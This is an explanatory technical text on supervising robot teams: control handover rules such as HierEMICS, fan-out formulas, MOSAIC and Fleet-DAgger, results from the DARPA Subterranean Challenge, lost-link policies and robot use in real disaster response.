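
HierEMICS ranks this information in a criticality hierarchy, which puts first whatever would do the most harm if the system got it wrong. Attention comes first, the operator's intention second and slow progress last. The software works down seven rules and applies the first that fits:

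1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, change nothing.
2. If the operator is looking away while driving and the robot is moving, switch to autonomy.
3. If the operator is looking away while driving and isn't exploring, switch to autonomy.
4. If the operator is driving and exploring, change nothing.
5. If progress is only slightly or moderately slow, change nothing.
6. If progress is very slow and the robot isn't reversing, switch control.
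7. If progress is very slow and the robot is reversing, change nothing.

The fourth rule covers an operator who drives over to read a hazard sign. HierEMICS recognizes the sign as a likely destination, so it does not reach the sixth rule.

Thirteen people used both switchers in a simulated disaster site, in varying order, while also solving puzzles about rotated objects.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
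|---|---|---|
| Struggles over control, as counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Struggles over control, as reported by the operator | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Changes started by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All changes of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload score (higher means harder) | 43.7 | 40.0 |

The differences in time and workload weren't significant, but the others were. (The paper prints a nonsignificant p-value of 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.) Eight people hit something with EMICS and three with HierEMICS. Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to operators trying to steer through tight spaces while the software kept taking control.

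This is good evidence that taking the operator's intention into account reduces struggles. It is weaker evidence that the robot should be able to take control at all, because the experiment had no condition in which only the person could switch. The course also seems to have suited the new rules well, since EMICS started 11.6 changes per run here, compared with 3.4 in the earlier test in a real building. HierEMICS also needs to be given the places of interest in advance, and rescuers in a collapsed building often won't know them.

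The seven rules also include no instruction for the robot to stop or call for help if it gets stuck while driving itself and the operator is looking away. In that case, the first rule keeps the robot in autonomy, which is better than giving control to someone who isn't looking.

Other groups have tried having the person and the software agree on handovers instead. Panagopoulos and colleagues cite one system in which control changes only if the other party consents, and another in which the person and the software negotiate and make concessions over time. Requiring consent would prevent most struggles over control, but it needs a time limit in case the person has left. A waiting period would be simpler. After a person takes back control, the robot could wait 30 seconds before trying to retake it, unless it detects an imminent collision.

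### Whether to refuse an override

Most people would want a robot to obey whenever someone takes control. The strongest reason is that a robot relies on its own sensors to decide when to refuse, and those may be what has failed. On the Air France flight, the aircraft lost its automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle when it lost reliable airspeed readings. A robot that keeps refusing commands because of bad readings could be worse than one with no such protection.

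Stop commands and steering commands need different rules. The robot should always accept a command to stop, and the law often requires a stop function, but the robot may need to choose how to stop. A legged robot can finish its step first, and a crane can hold its load instead of releasing it. In *Hector UI*, the supervisor can pause or stop the mission at any time but has to halt it before making changes that the robot's current program doesn't support. This seems a good general pattern because it makes the safest intervention the easiest.

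Designers can reasonably put conditions on taking over the steering. The robot can wait until the operator's signal is working and the controls match, as in the design proposed after the Predator crash. It can also ignore people who don't have permission to command it, which matters if bystanders can reach a control panel or the robot responds to speech. In both cases, the robot should immediately show why it hasn't transferred control and stay in a safe state if it can.

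The hard case is when an authorized person with working controls gives a command that the robot predicts will cause harm, such as driving a rover down a slope that will tip it over. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument against always giving people the final say is somewhat persuasive here. The robot should probably stop and explain, then let the person confirm the command with a separate, deliberate action, because the person may have information that the robot lacks, for example that the "slope" is a shadow.

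An absolute refusal is harder to justify. It might be right if the command would injure someone, the robot can detect this very reliably, and refusing leaves everyone safe. A robot arm that won't swing into a space where it can feel a person's body would meet all three conditions, but a robot that won't give up control because it expects to finish sooner would meet none.

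## Setting how many robots one person supervises

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once, depends on average neglect time and average interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it to get it working acceptably again.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, combine the two in a simple formula:

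*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it then needs attention gives the number of other robots the person can attend to in the meantime, and adding 1 counts the first robot. If each robot works for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the person can help four others before the first needs them again, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is five.

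Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* from each robot's attention demand, the fraction of the person's time it takes up. Here each robot takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or 20%, so five robots take up all of the person's time.

This assumes that the person can start helping immediately. Suppose they first wait 10 seconds for the robot's video to load and then spend 20 seconds working out what has happened. Each interaction now takes 60 seconds, and the fan-out falls to 120 / 60 + 1, or three. If the supervisor walks between field robots, interaction time also includes the walk.

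Crandall and colleagues call the formula an upper bound. It applies to identical robots that don't depend on each other, unlike those in the assembly team. For a mixed team, the researchers check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others.

Suppose three robots each need 30 seconds of attention, but two have a neglect time of 120 seconds and the third has only 40. The third robot fails the check because helping the other two takes 60 seconds, which is longer than its neglect time. A designer who used the average neglect time of 93 seconds would expect a fan-out of four. The person could still manage all three by returning to the third robot after helping each of the others, but would have only 10 seconds free in every 70.

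Neglect time also depends on more than the robot. It is shorter when the standard of acceptable work is stricter or the site has more obstacles per square meter. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner, and that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by making the robot drive more slowly. A high fan-out is therefore not a useful goal in itself.

### When several robots need help at once

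Even a fan-out of three is optimistic, because the formula assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced. Suppose instead that the neglect time and interaction time vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 120 and 60 seconds, and that a robot that needs help stops and waits its turn.

| Robots | Time the person is busy | Average number of robots working unaided | Average wait before help begins |
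|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 1.6 | 48 s |
| 4 | 90% | 1.8 | 85 s |
| 5 | 96% | 1.9 | 131 s |

With perfect timing, two of the three robots would always be working while the person helped the third. With random timing, an average of 1.6 robots are working, even though the person is free a fifth of the time. Adding two more robots would get very little more work done and would nearly triple the wait for help.

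Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding this leveling off in trials by adding robots until the team stops improving. A quicker method is to give someone more robots than they can handle and regularly count how many are working acceptably. Either result can be misleading if the task itself limits how many robots are useful. With only two targets to reach, for example, a third robot won't help however good the supervisor is.

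Interaction time is harder to measure, because most of the effort is mental and an observer can't tell whether someone looking at a screen is thinking about the robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then use the formula to calculate interaction effort.

### MOSAIC, a team with one operator

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes software for supervising a mixed team of robots and reports a field trial in a Swiss quarry, which stood in for a lunar prospecting site. The planned team had five robots. Three were four-legged scouts, which explore and look for promising rocks: two ANYmals, named Dodo and Dilly, and a Spot with an arm. The other two were Donkey, an ANYmal with a microscope and a spectrometer, and a wheeled Husky with an X-ray instrument and a grinder for cleaning rock surfaces.

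The operator can intervene at three levels. At mission level, the robots choose their own objectives, and the operator adds, removes or reprioritizes objectives for the whole team. At task level, the operator changes what one robot is doing, for example by sending it to a particular position. At driver level, the operator controls one robot's movements directly, though its software may still keep it from hitting obstacles. Each robot is meant to stay at mission level as long as possible.

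MOSAIC represents every objective as a point of interest, which combines a place with a result the team wants there. In the trial, the possible tasks were to go somewhere, explore, inspect a possible rock, measure the ground or measure a rock. The operator can mark a rock for measurement without choosing a robot or planning the steps. For this task, Donkey would use its microscope or spectrometer, while Husky would grind the surface before using its X-ray instrument.

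A robot that needs a new objective gives each unclaimed point a score, called its utility:

*utility = the sum of each feature × its weight*

The features include a reward for the type of point, based on how well the robot can do the task there, and penalties for distance and battery use. As an invented example, suppose measuring a rock earns either robot a reward of 20, and each meter of travel subtracts 0.5 for Donkey and 1 for Husky. A rock 25 meters away scores 7.5 for Donkey and −5 for Husky, so Husky does not go to it.

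To save computing time, the robot first roughly estimates each point's score from straight-line distances. It drops any point with a negative score and any point for which another robot has registered a higher score. It then scores the remaining points in more detail, picks the best, and repeats this from where it would be after finishing that job.

The robot shares the resulting multi-step plan with the others. Later points count for less, so a robot that would reach a rock as its third stop is less likely to block one that could go there now. The robot claims only the first point. If the attempt fails, the software records the failure and releases the point for another try.

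This method is fast, and an operator can adjust the weights, but it doesn't guarantee the best overall plan. After Husky slipped on wet ground on earlier days, the group gave it a high travel penalty. In the final run, it mostly stayed near the start.

### What the trial measured

The final run lasted 40 minutes, and the operator could not see the robots directly. According to the paper's abstract, one robot failed completely during the mission, but according to its detailed account, water damaged that robot, Dodo, before the final run, so the operator supervised four robots. The trial shows that the team could start without one of its robots, but not that it could cope with losing one partway through.

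| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 82.3% | 14 of 17 measurements by Donkey and Husky, not exploration |
| Autonomy ratio | 86% | Robots' time spent pursuing objectives or planning, as a share of that time plus the operator's driving and troubleshooting |
| Operator workload | 78.2% | Driving (31.4%), monitoring (27.3%) and troubleshooting (19.5%), as shares of the mission |
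| Robot downtime | 52% | Time not spent pursuing objectives, including planning |

Time spent planning counts toward both the autonomy ratio and downtime, so a robot can have a high autonomy ratio while getting little done. The measured downtime is also too high because Husky's software often failed to record that the robot was working. Without Husky, downtime was 37.8%.

The operator also had help from geologists at a second station, who chose the exact spots to measure. The operator then adjusted the position of the robot's arm.

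In *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators*, Richter, Oberacker and colleagues (2026) estimated the operator's workload from video after the field tests. They found this "feasible but noisy" and recommend that future systems log the operator's actions automatically. They didn't use a workload questionnaire, because field tests are stressful anyway, particularly for an operator who helped develop the system.

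### Whether the operator could manage a sixth robot

An autonomy ratio of 86% means an attention demand of 14%, which would give a fan-out of about seven robots. But four robots alone gave the operator a workload of 78.2%, or about 19.6% each, which gives a fan-out of about five. The estimates differ mainly because the autonomy ratio leaves out monitoring, so a designer who relied on that ratio would overestimate how many robots the operator could handle.

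If workload grew in proportion to the number of robots, the planned team of five would take up 98% of the operator's time. A sixth robot would raise that to 117%, so the operator would be able to supervise five at most.

The real growth could be slower. Without Dodo, the robot that detected rocks automatically, the operator had to create points of interest by hand, and much of the troubleshooting came from a software and network fault on Spot. Even without troubleshooting, six robots would take up about 88% of the operator's time, which is still too much for someone who has to respond to surprises.

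The type of robot the designer adds also matters. Dilly needed manual driving for 0.1% of the mission, Husky for 4.3%, Donkey for 12.4% and Spot for 17.0%. Another robot like Dilly would mainly add monitoring, while another Donkey would regularly need someone to position it for measurements. These figures come from one operator on one 40-minute run, so they are more useful for identifying what takes up the operator's time than for setting a limit on the number of robots.

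Oberacker and colleagues think 78% is too high for long missions, because the operator has to stay attentive during failures and measurements. They suggest an automatic task queue, so that the operator doesn't have to keep working out which task is most urgent. They also recommend a separate person for teleoperation, since it's hard to drive a robot precisely while watching the rest of the team.

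Their next aim is to have two or three operators manage about ten robots, or three to five robots per person, which is roughly the ratio they already had. Having more operators would let them specialize and cover for each other, which may be more useful than raising the ratio.

### Choosing which robot gets help

The supervisor first has to know that a robot needs help. In an experiment reported in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. Without an alert, they took significantly longer to notice that the robot had stopped if it had been following a planned path than if they had been driving it. Alerting them with a sound and a flashing icon removed the difference.

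When several robots are waiting, first come, first served is the easiest rule to follow, and every robot eventually gets its turn, but it can waste a lot of time. Suppose three robots ask at almost the same time for help that will take 90, 20 and 10 seconds. If the person helps them in that order, they wait an average of 67 seconds for help to begin, compared with 13 seconds in the opposite order. Taking the shortest job first requires a good estimate of how long each job will take, and a steady supply of short jobs could leave a long one waiting indefinitely.

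Under priority by risk, the supervisor first helps the robot whose situation could cause the most harm. A robot stopped in the path of other vehicles should get help before one parked in an empty corner, even if its request came later. This method is weak when the risk estimate comes from the same sensors that have just failed, as it may. A sensible default would be to sort requests into a few broad risk classes and handle those within each class first come, first served.

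All these rules deal with robots that have already asked for help. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, also consider helping a robot before it gets stuck. They treat the problem as a restless bandit, in which a gambler chooses which of several slot machines to play and the machines change even when nobody is playing them. Robots likewise keep moving, or get into trouble, while the person is busy elsewhere.

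The method gives each robot a number called a Whittle index. If an operator's help had a price, the index would be the price at which it makes no difference whether the robot gets help now or goes without. Suppose one robot is stuck where help seldom works and has an index of 2. Another is still moving but is about to cross ground where it often fails, and has an index of 5. A single operator should go to the moving robot, which has the higher index.

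The software calculates each robot's indices separately and in advance, so adding a robot doesn't require recalculating the others. Finding the best possible plan means considering every combination of robots, which soon becomes impractical.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the method on simulated delivery robots. With up to four robots and two operators, its cost stayed within 13% of the best possible. In larger tests, it did best of the practical methods, and helping only robots that were already stuck did worst. These results strongly support helping robots early, but only if the estimates are right. The simulation assumed known chances of success and failure, independent robots, equally skilled operators, and no time spent regaining situation awareness.

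Rosenfeld, Agmon, Maksimov and Kraus (2017) took another approach, developing an agent that advises a single operator on which robot to help. As Dahiya and colleagues describe it, the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the expected results of each choice. Their version assumes that no robot gets any more help after those steps, which keeps the calculation manageable but can make the method shortsighted. With three operators and nine robots, looking two steps ahead took about a minute, while looking up the indices took about two millionths of a second.

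Slow calculation matters less when one operator supervises a few robots. The operator can also reject advice when they have information the software lacks, for example that a "stuck" robot is waiting for a person to pass. The simulations couldn't measure this advantage, but judging the advice also takes the operator time. A display that recommends one robot and gives a short reason would probably be enough.

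People may also change how they work instead of following any queue. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 23 people each guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. When the robots needed a lot of guidance in a complicated maze, people stopped trying to serve each robot in turn. They spread the robots out and guided whichever was near a goal, ignoring distant goals. They did better than the researchers' model predicted. A queue should therefore let the supervisor reassign tasks as well as answer requests.

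### Using corrections to train the robots

A person who corrects a robot also produces an example of what it should have done. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses these examples to train a fleet of robots that all run the same control program. A correction to one robot can then prevent the same mistake in all of them.

At each step, Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free. Fleet-DAgger adds the supervisors' actions to its training data and updates the program that the robots share.

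The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend ranks robots in this order:

1. Robots that have failed and can't continue without a person.
2. Robots that are uncertain what to do, for example because several copies of the program, trained on different data, disagree.
3. Robots that are likely to fail soon.

At the start of training, the software leaves failed robots idle and has people give demonstrations instead, because restarting a robot that will soon fail again teaches it nothing.

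The group measured return on human effort, which is the fleet's success relative to the human time spent helping it, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots and programs acting as 10 human supervisors, their version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with. The advantage was small in a physical test, where two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks.

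Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a poorer guide with real people because a person may choose any of several equally good actions, so the robot learns to be uncertain when it needs no help. Their model also assumes perfect situation awareness and instant switching between robots, so it leaves out the 30 seconds that reduced the fan-out from five to three.

Learning can raise fan-out, but perhaps by less than designers hope. If training doubles the neglect time in that example to 240 seconds and interactions still take 60, the fan-out rises from three to five. But the robots will probably learn to handle the easy problems first. If the problems left for the supervisor take 90 seconds each, the fan-out is only 3.7.

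Software can also learn which robots a person should help. Hoque and colleagues describe a system by Swamy and others that learned from a person's choices while they supervised four robots, then helped that person supervise 12. In Fleet-DAgger, by contrast, the designers set the order of priority, and only the robots' control program learns.

Learning to divide tasks among the robots is a separate problem, and in 2026 Oberacker and colleagues still chose hand-set weights for MOSAIC. They argue that training time and memory grow quickly with team size, and that a program trained for a fixed team needs retraining when the team changes, as theirs did when Dodo failed. They also rejected a large language model as coordinator because it would need a constant connection to outside computers. This objection is weaker if the model can run on site.

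### Staffing for the busiest moments

A single ratio of robots to people doesn't show peaks in demand. Suppose 20 robots each need help 10% of the time, independently. On average, two need help at once, but more than two would need help 32% of the time, so two people would be too few for nearly a third of the time. Keeping shortages below 1% of the time would take six people, or about three robots per person instead of ten.

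Supervisors are overloaded less often when they share responsibility for all the robots. If four people each supervise five robots, then 29% of the time at least one of them will have more requests than they can answer. If the same four people can help any of the 20 robots, the team will have more requests than it can answer only 4% of the time. However, sharing reduces situation awareness, because each person may have to help a robot they haven't been following.

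*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) applies similar reasoning to automated cars merging onto a highway. A remote supervisor takes control only when the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a set time. Hickert and colleagues calculate the probability that too few supervisors will be free, and aim for reliability as high as 99.9999%. They find that cars that make room for each other can reduce the need for supervisors by orders of magnitude, so preventing requests for help can be more effective than hiring more supervisors.

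Such probabilities understate the risk if one event can affect many robots at once. Low sun can blind every camera that faces west, and a failed radio relay can cut off half the team. If 20 robots all stop and each needs 60 seconds of help, six people will take three minutes to reach the last of them, even if requests are usually rare.

Designers should therefore provide enough supervisors for the largest group of robots that could plausibly need help at once from a cause the designers can name. Most of these supervisors would often have little to do. The number needed depends on how long the robots can wait. If they can all stop safely for an hour, a small staff may be enough, because waiting only loses working time. But if one of them can hold its safe state for only two minutes, someone has to reach it within that time.

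The designer can also reduce how many robots are likely to need help at once. MOSAIC's operator avoided sending several robots into the same dangerous area at the same time, and a scheduler could similarly stagger difficult tasks. If several robots could still plausibly need help together, and the last one helped would wait longer than is safe, the team needs more supervisors or fewer robots.

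## Applying it to search and rescue

A crew that sends robots into a collapsed mine or building can't count on the conditions a good handover needs. Nobody has a current map, so records of how the robots performed elsewhere may be a poor guide to when they will need help. Rock and concrete block radio signals, so a robot may lose contact just as it gets stuck. The people overseeing the robots may have been working for many hours. They also take orders from an incident commander, who runs the rescue and can change its priorities or call everyone out.

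Mistakes are also more serious. A robot that pushes the wrong piece of rubble could injure the survivor it was looking for. Even standing still, which is usually safe, can do harm if the robot blocks the only passage to a trapped person.

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million contest, tested robot teams under many of these conditions. Emergency workers helped DARPA design it.

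### The 2021 final

The final took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, on a course that combined tunnels, underground city structures and caves. Each of the eight teams had an hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones, gas leaks and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. A report earned a point if it gave the right type of object and located it to within 5 meters. Each team could submit only 45 reports. The robots had to cope with smoke, stairs and narrow gaps, and one opening closed behind any robot that went through it.

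In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, only one person per team could communicate with the robots once they were on the course. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) explains that this rule pushed teams to make their robots more autonomous.

Two teams tied at 23 points. CERBERUS, a partnership of universities and companies from several countries, won because it made its last successful report with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, made its last with under 30 seconds left. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the Australian team's robots, and *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how its supervisor controlled them.

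| | CERBERUS | CSIRO Data61 |
|---|---|---|
| Main robots | Four legged robots, and a wheeled robot that carried a radio on the end of a fiber-optic cable | Two legged robots, two tracked robots and two drones |
| What the supervisor did | Gave each robot an area to explore, drove the wheeled robot into place, and checked the robots' reports | Marked areas as urgent, assigned some tasks, and checked the robots' reports |
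| What the robots did alone | Chose routes, avoided obstacles, detected objects and returned to contact | The same, and also divided most of the tasks among themselves |
| After the link failed | Explored for a set time if the supervisor had allowed it, and otherwise went back until contact returned | Could go on exploring, and headed toward the base to exchange data |
| Score | 23 | 23 |

The main difference was who divided the work. CERBERUS's supervisor assigned tasks by hand, while CSIRO Data61's robots bid for each task, and the robot best placed and equipped for it took it. Their supervisor could still assign a task directly, or mark a region so that the robots gave priority to exploring it or any path through it. Robinson and colleagues call this directed autonomy, and report that it was the team's most effective way of working in the contest.

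Directed autonomy would also fit how an incident commander gives orders, because a commander is more likely to want the east stairwell searched first than to care which robot does it. But each team had only one scored run, and the teams tied, so the final doesn't show that either way of dividing the work is better.

Team MARBLE placed third with 18 points. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) explains that each of the team's robots could work without human help, so the supervisor did not have to manage them one by one.

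At an earlier event in the challenge, the team Coordinated Robotics had relied on teleoperation. Its operator drove one robot in until the video began to fail, backed it into radio range and left it there as a relay, then drove the next robot past it. For the final, the team combined manual driving with some autonomous exploration and scored 2 points. That score is weak evidence against teleoperation, because the team funded itself and had only four months to prepare for the earlier event.

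### What the supervisor added

Robinson and colleagues measured the supervisor's contribution by testing CSIRO Data61's robots with and without direction. They ran 12 missions of 30 minutes each on three outdoor courses, with 16 objects to find per mission. The two operators had each taken part in about 100 earlier runs. The operator could direct or drive the robots in half the missions, but could only confirm their reports in the rest.

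The directed teams found 90 of 96 objects and the undirected teams 81. (The paper's results for individual missions add up to 79 for the undirected teams, so the total of 81 seems to include two objects reported after time ran out.) Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the directed team found 14 objects and the undirected team 7. A new obstacle had created a narrow gap that delayed the undirected robots, but an operator got the directed robots past it. In the other five pairs, the directed teams found 76 of 80 objects and the undirected teams 72.

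The operators drove the robots for only about two minutes per mission. They mostly set priorities and let the robots do the rest, so their main value seems to have been rescuing robots from occasional bad situations. However, the researchers had placed radio relays around the course beforehand. In a real collapse, the narrow gap might be just where the operator has no contact with the robot.

Directing the robots also made operators slower to read their reports. On average, a report went unread for 1 minute 43 seconds in directed missions, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in undirected ones. In one directed mission, a robot detected a mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't review the report until almost 11 minutes into the run. A delay that long could matter a great deal to a real survivor. However, fast review wasn't a goal of the experiment, and the operators always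 did the undirected mission second, when they had already seen the objects.

CERBERUS had a similar problem in the final. One robot sent 30 reports of gas in five minutes because the team had set its detector to respond at half the official concentration. The supervisor had to work through these while directing the other robots, and scored no points between the 15th and 33rd minutes. The reports were in order of arrival, so a report of a survivor would have had to wait behind the gas reports.

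A rescue team should put possible survivors at the front of the queue and combine repeated reports of the same object. CSIRO Data61's robots did some of this filtering before they sent anything. Their detectors produced many false alarms because they were meant to miss few objects, so the software tracked each detection over time and passed on far fewer candidates.

Tranzatto and colleagues also found that switching between robots was slow, because the supervisor had to request the new robot's map or sensor data and wait up to several seconds for it. The team's legged robots could carry eight radio relays, but the supervisor placed only three, partly because there wasn't enough time to think about where to put them.

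Operators can also make things worse by taking over. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. One of their operators recalled a cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy and took control, causing robots to roll over and damage their hardware. After watching the undirected missions, the operators said they would intervene less.

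### When nobody can reach the robot

CERBERUS's supervisor could tell a robot to stay in radio range or let it explore beyond it for a set time. If a robot without permission to leave lost contact, it immediately retraced its path until the link returned. In the final, the permitted exploration times ranged from 5 to 13 minutes, and the return could take as long again. The robots stored what they found and sent it when they were back in range.

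Two of these robots met obstacles that had appeared on their routes. In both cases, the software kept trying to retrace the robot's path but couldn't get past the obstacle. Only the supervisor could cancel this behavior, and did so for the robot in radio range, then sent it to explore elsewhere. The other robot was out of range and stayed stuck for the rest of the hour, and the supervisor didn't realize that it was still working.

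The second robot was stuck because its designers had allowed only a person to cancel a failed return, and that person was out of contact with the robot. A robot has to be able to make any decision on its own that it might need to make while out of contact.

Keeping every robot in radio range avoids this problem but limits the search. In two 30-minute practice runs, CERBERUS scored 7 points in the first, when it let a robot leave radio range, and 6 in the second, when it kept them all in range and they covered less new ground. But the robot that left radio range caught a foot in a railway track and shut down. DARPA also rearranged the course between the runs, so the scores are not a fair comparison.

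CSIRO Data61 had the robots exchange data whenever they could, which reduced the impact of losing one. One robot could carry another's findings back to the base, and any robot could continue another's unfinished exploration. This is a useful backup, but it can't recover anything a robot found after its last exchange.

### Deriving a lost-link policy

A lost-link policy has to specify which tasks a robot continues without contact, for how long, and what makes it return. The time limit depends on how long the crew can wait for news, how much battery the robot has, and how likely it is to get stuck.

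Suppose a robot explores for *B* minutes beyond radio range and then takes up to *B* minutes to return. If it finds a survivor just after losing contact and keeps exploring, the crew may not hear about the survivor for 2*B* minutes. Turning back as soon as it finds someone halves the longest delay to *B* minutes, for a survivor at the far end of the trip.

Let *D* be the longest acceptable delay, *E* the remaining battery time and *R* a reserve for problems on the way back. The limit on exploration is then:

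*B = the smaller of D and (E − R) / 2*

A robot with 50 minutes of battery that keeps 10 in reserve can explore for 20 minutes before it has to turn back. If the commander wants to hear about a survivor within 10 minutes, the robot can explore for only 10.

The risk of getting stuck also favors short trips. Suppose a robot out of contact gets permanently stuck at random, about once an hour on average. Its chance of returning from a trip of 2*B* minutes is *e^(−2B/60)*. The table shows the average amount of exploration the crew would hear about from an hour of trips.

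| Exploration per trip | Trips in an hour | Chance of returning from each trip | Average exploration reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 85% | 17.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 72% | 16.0 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 37% | 11.0 minutes |

Three trips of 10 minutes are much better than one of 30. Trips of 5 minutes are only slightly better than trips of 10, and they require the supervisor to give the robot a new task twice as often. This fits the view of Tranzatto and colleagues that short, frequent trips were worthwhile in the final, despite putting a slightly heavier load on the supervisor.

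The calculation assumes that some ground near the edge of radio range is always unexplored. Once the nearby ground has been searched, a robot would spend most of a short trip crossing it. The crew then needs longer trips or, better, another radio relay.

A policy for a rescue robot might look like this, with times that a real crew would need to set from its own trials:

| What the robot is doing when the link fails | What it does next | When it stops or returns |
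|---|---|---|
| Moving under a person's direct control | Stops in a safe state | After 30 seconds without contact, it retraces its path to the last place it had a signal. |
| Exploring, with permission to leave radio range | Continues and stores its findings | It returns at the time limit, at the battery reserve, or on finding a probable survivor. |
| Exploring, without that permission | Retraces its path | It stops when contact returns. |
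| Moving rubble, opening a door or touching a person | Stops moving but keeps holding any load | It waits for a person and never finishes the job alone. |
| Relaying radio signals for other robots | Stays where it is | It leaves only if the crew has arranged a replacement. |
| Returning along a path that is now blocked | Looks for another way back, exploring if necessary | If it finds none, it parks clear of the passage and turns on a light and a radio beacon. |

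A robot that is holding up a load can wait for help only as long as its battery lasts. Before the robot starts, the crew should know how long that is and who could reach it in that time.

The word "probable" matters because detectors produce many false alarms. If a robot turned back for every faint sign of a person, it might never get far. It could look again from another angle, then decide whether to turn back using a threshold like Horvitz's, which weighs the harm of a wasted trip against that of a late report.

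Once contact returns, the robot should report probable survivors first, then send the rest of its data. It should ignore any movement commands the supervisor sent before the link failed, because the situation may have changed.

Part of this policy could also apply when the supervisor is in contact but too busy to answer. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a test of this with 19 students and a simulated robot in a damaged office building. Each student had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible while solving puzzles. After every action, the robot gave the student 10 seconds to choose the next one. If the student didn't answer, one version of the robot followed its own plan and the other kept waiting.

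With a student's help, the waiting robot did no better than the planning robot did alone, even though only the students knew which doors might be blocked. But in the simulation, a wrong choice could only lose the robot time. The result therefore supports a short limit on how long a robot waits for an answer while exploring, but it doesn't support letting a robot move rubble because nobody answered.

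### Who drives at real disasters

Robots at real disasters have generally been less autonomous than those in the contest. Oberacker and colleagues wrote in 2026 that robots in search and rescue and other dangerous work are still mainly teleoperated, with limited help from software for tasks such as avoiding collisions. Each robot therefore needs the continuous attention of at least one skilled operator.

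Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has studied and taken part in many disaster deployments, proposed with Jennifer Burke a starting estimate for the size of a safe crew:

*people = vehicles + payloads + 1*

A payload is equipment, such as a camera, that needs its own operator, and the extra person looks after safety. One robot with one camera would need three people. Four such robots would need nine, whereas one person supervised all four of CERBERUS's legged robots. The formula applies to robots that people drive, so it doesn't show that the contest's ratio was unsafe, but the comparison shows how much crew size depends on the level of autonomy.

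Two European research projects took robots to Italian towns after earthquakes. NIFTi sent ground and flying robots to Mirandola in 2012 to assess damage to historic buildings. TRADR, its successor, went to Amatrice in 2016, where the fire service wanted 3D models of two damaged churches. Operators there drove the ground robots by remote control without a direct view of them. Both missions surveyed buildings, so the crews could work more slowly than in a search for survivors.

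Kyiv's emergency service has had a robotics and drone team since 2025. According to UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* (November 2026), the team's leader, Inna Kovtun, had no technical background when she started and learned to operate the machines in Austria, at a manufacturer of firefighting robots, and then in Germany. One of the machines can lift damaged cars, which may be blocking the way to people trapped in a building. Kovtun calls robots "an excellent tool in skilled hands" and doesn't expect them to replace people. The crews often work for hours under the threat of a second strike.

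In China, some emergency drones are used mainly to restore radio links. After floods in Guangxi in July 2026, the emergency ministry sent two large Wing Loong drones at the request of local authorities. China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) reports that they restored mobile coverage to flooded villages and that more than 180 people connected to it. Other drones delivered supplies, and robotic boats replaced rescuers in dangerous water. These results don't show how much of the work the machines did without a human operator.

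A drone that carries the network has the same problem as the assembly team's camera robot, because others depend on it staying in place. If it leaves to refuel, every robot and rescuer using its signal may lose contact at the same time. The crew should therefore plan its departure as a handover to a second drone.

The Guangxi floods also show that an incident commander may not control every machine at a disaster. Volunteers brought dozens of their own drones to carry food and medicine. A commander could order the volunteers to land their drones, but might have no radio link to the drones and no list of the people flying them.

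American fire departments have also been adding robots. Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) describes how the New York City department, the largest in the country, brought in drones and ground robots over 14 years. According to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), the Los Angeles fire department values its robots most for keeping crews out of conditions they might not survive.

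### Why crews still drive by hand

The Los Angeles view suggests one reason why field practice differs from the contest. A teleoperated robot already keeps the firefighter out of the fire. Making it autonomous would mainly reduce the number of operators, which matters less to a department with enough trained people than to a contest team allowed only one operator.

The tasks also differ. The contest's robots mostly had to explore, recognize objects and report their positions, and a wrong report used up one of their 45 attempts. The machines in Kyiv move heavy things near people, so a mistake could kill someone. Software that recognizes a backpack can't predict whether lifting a car will bring down a wall.

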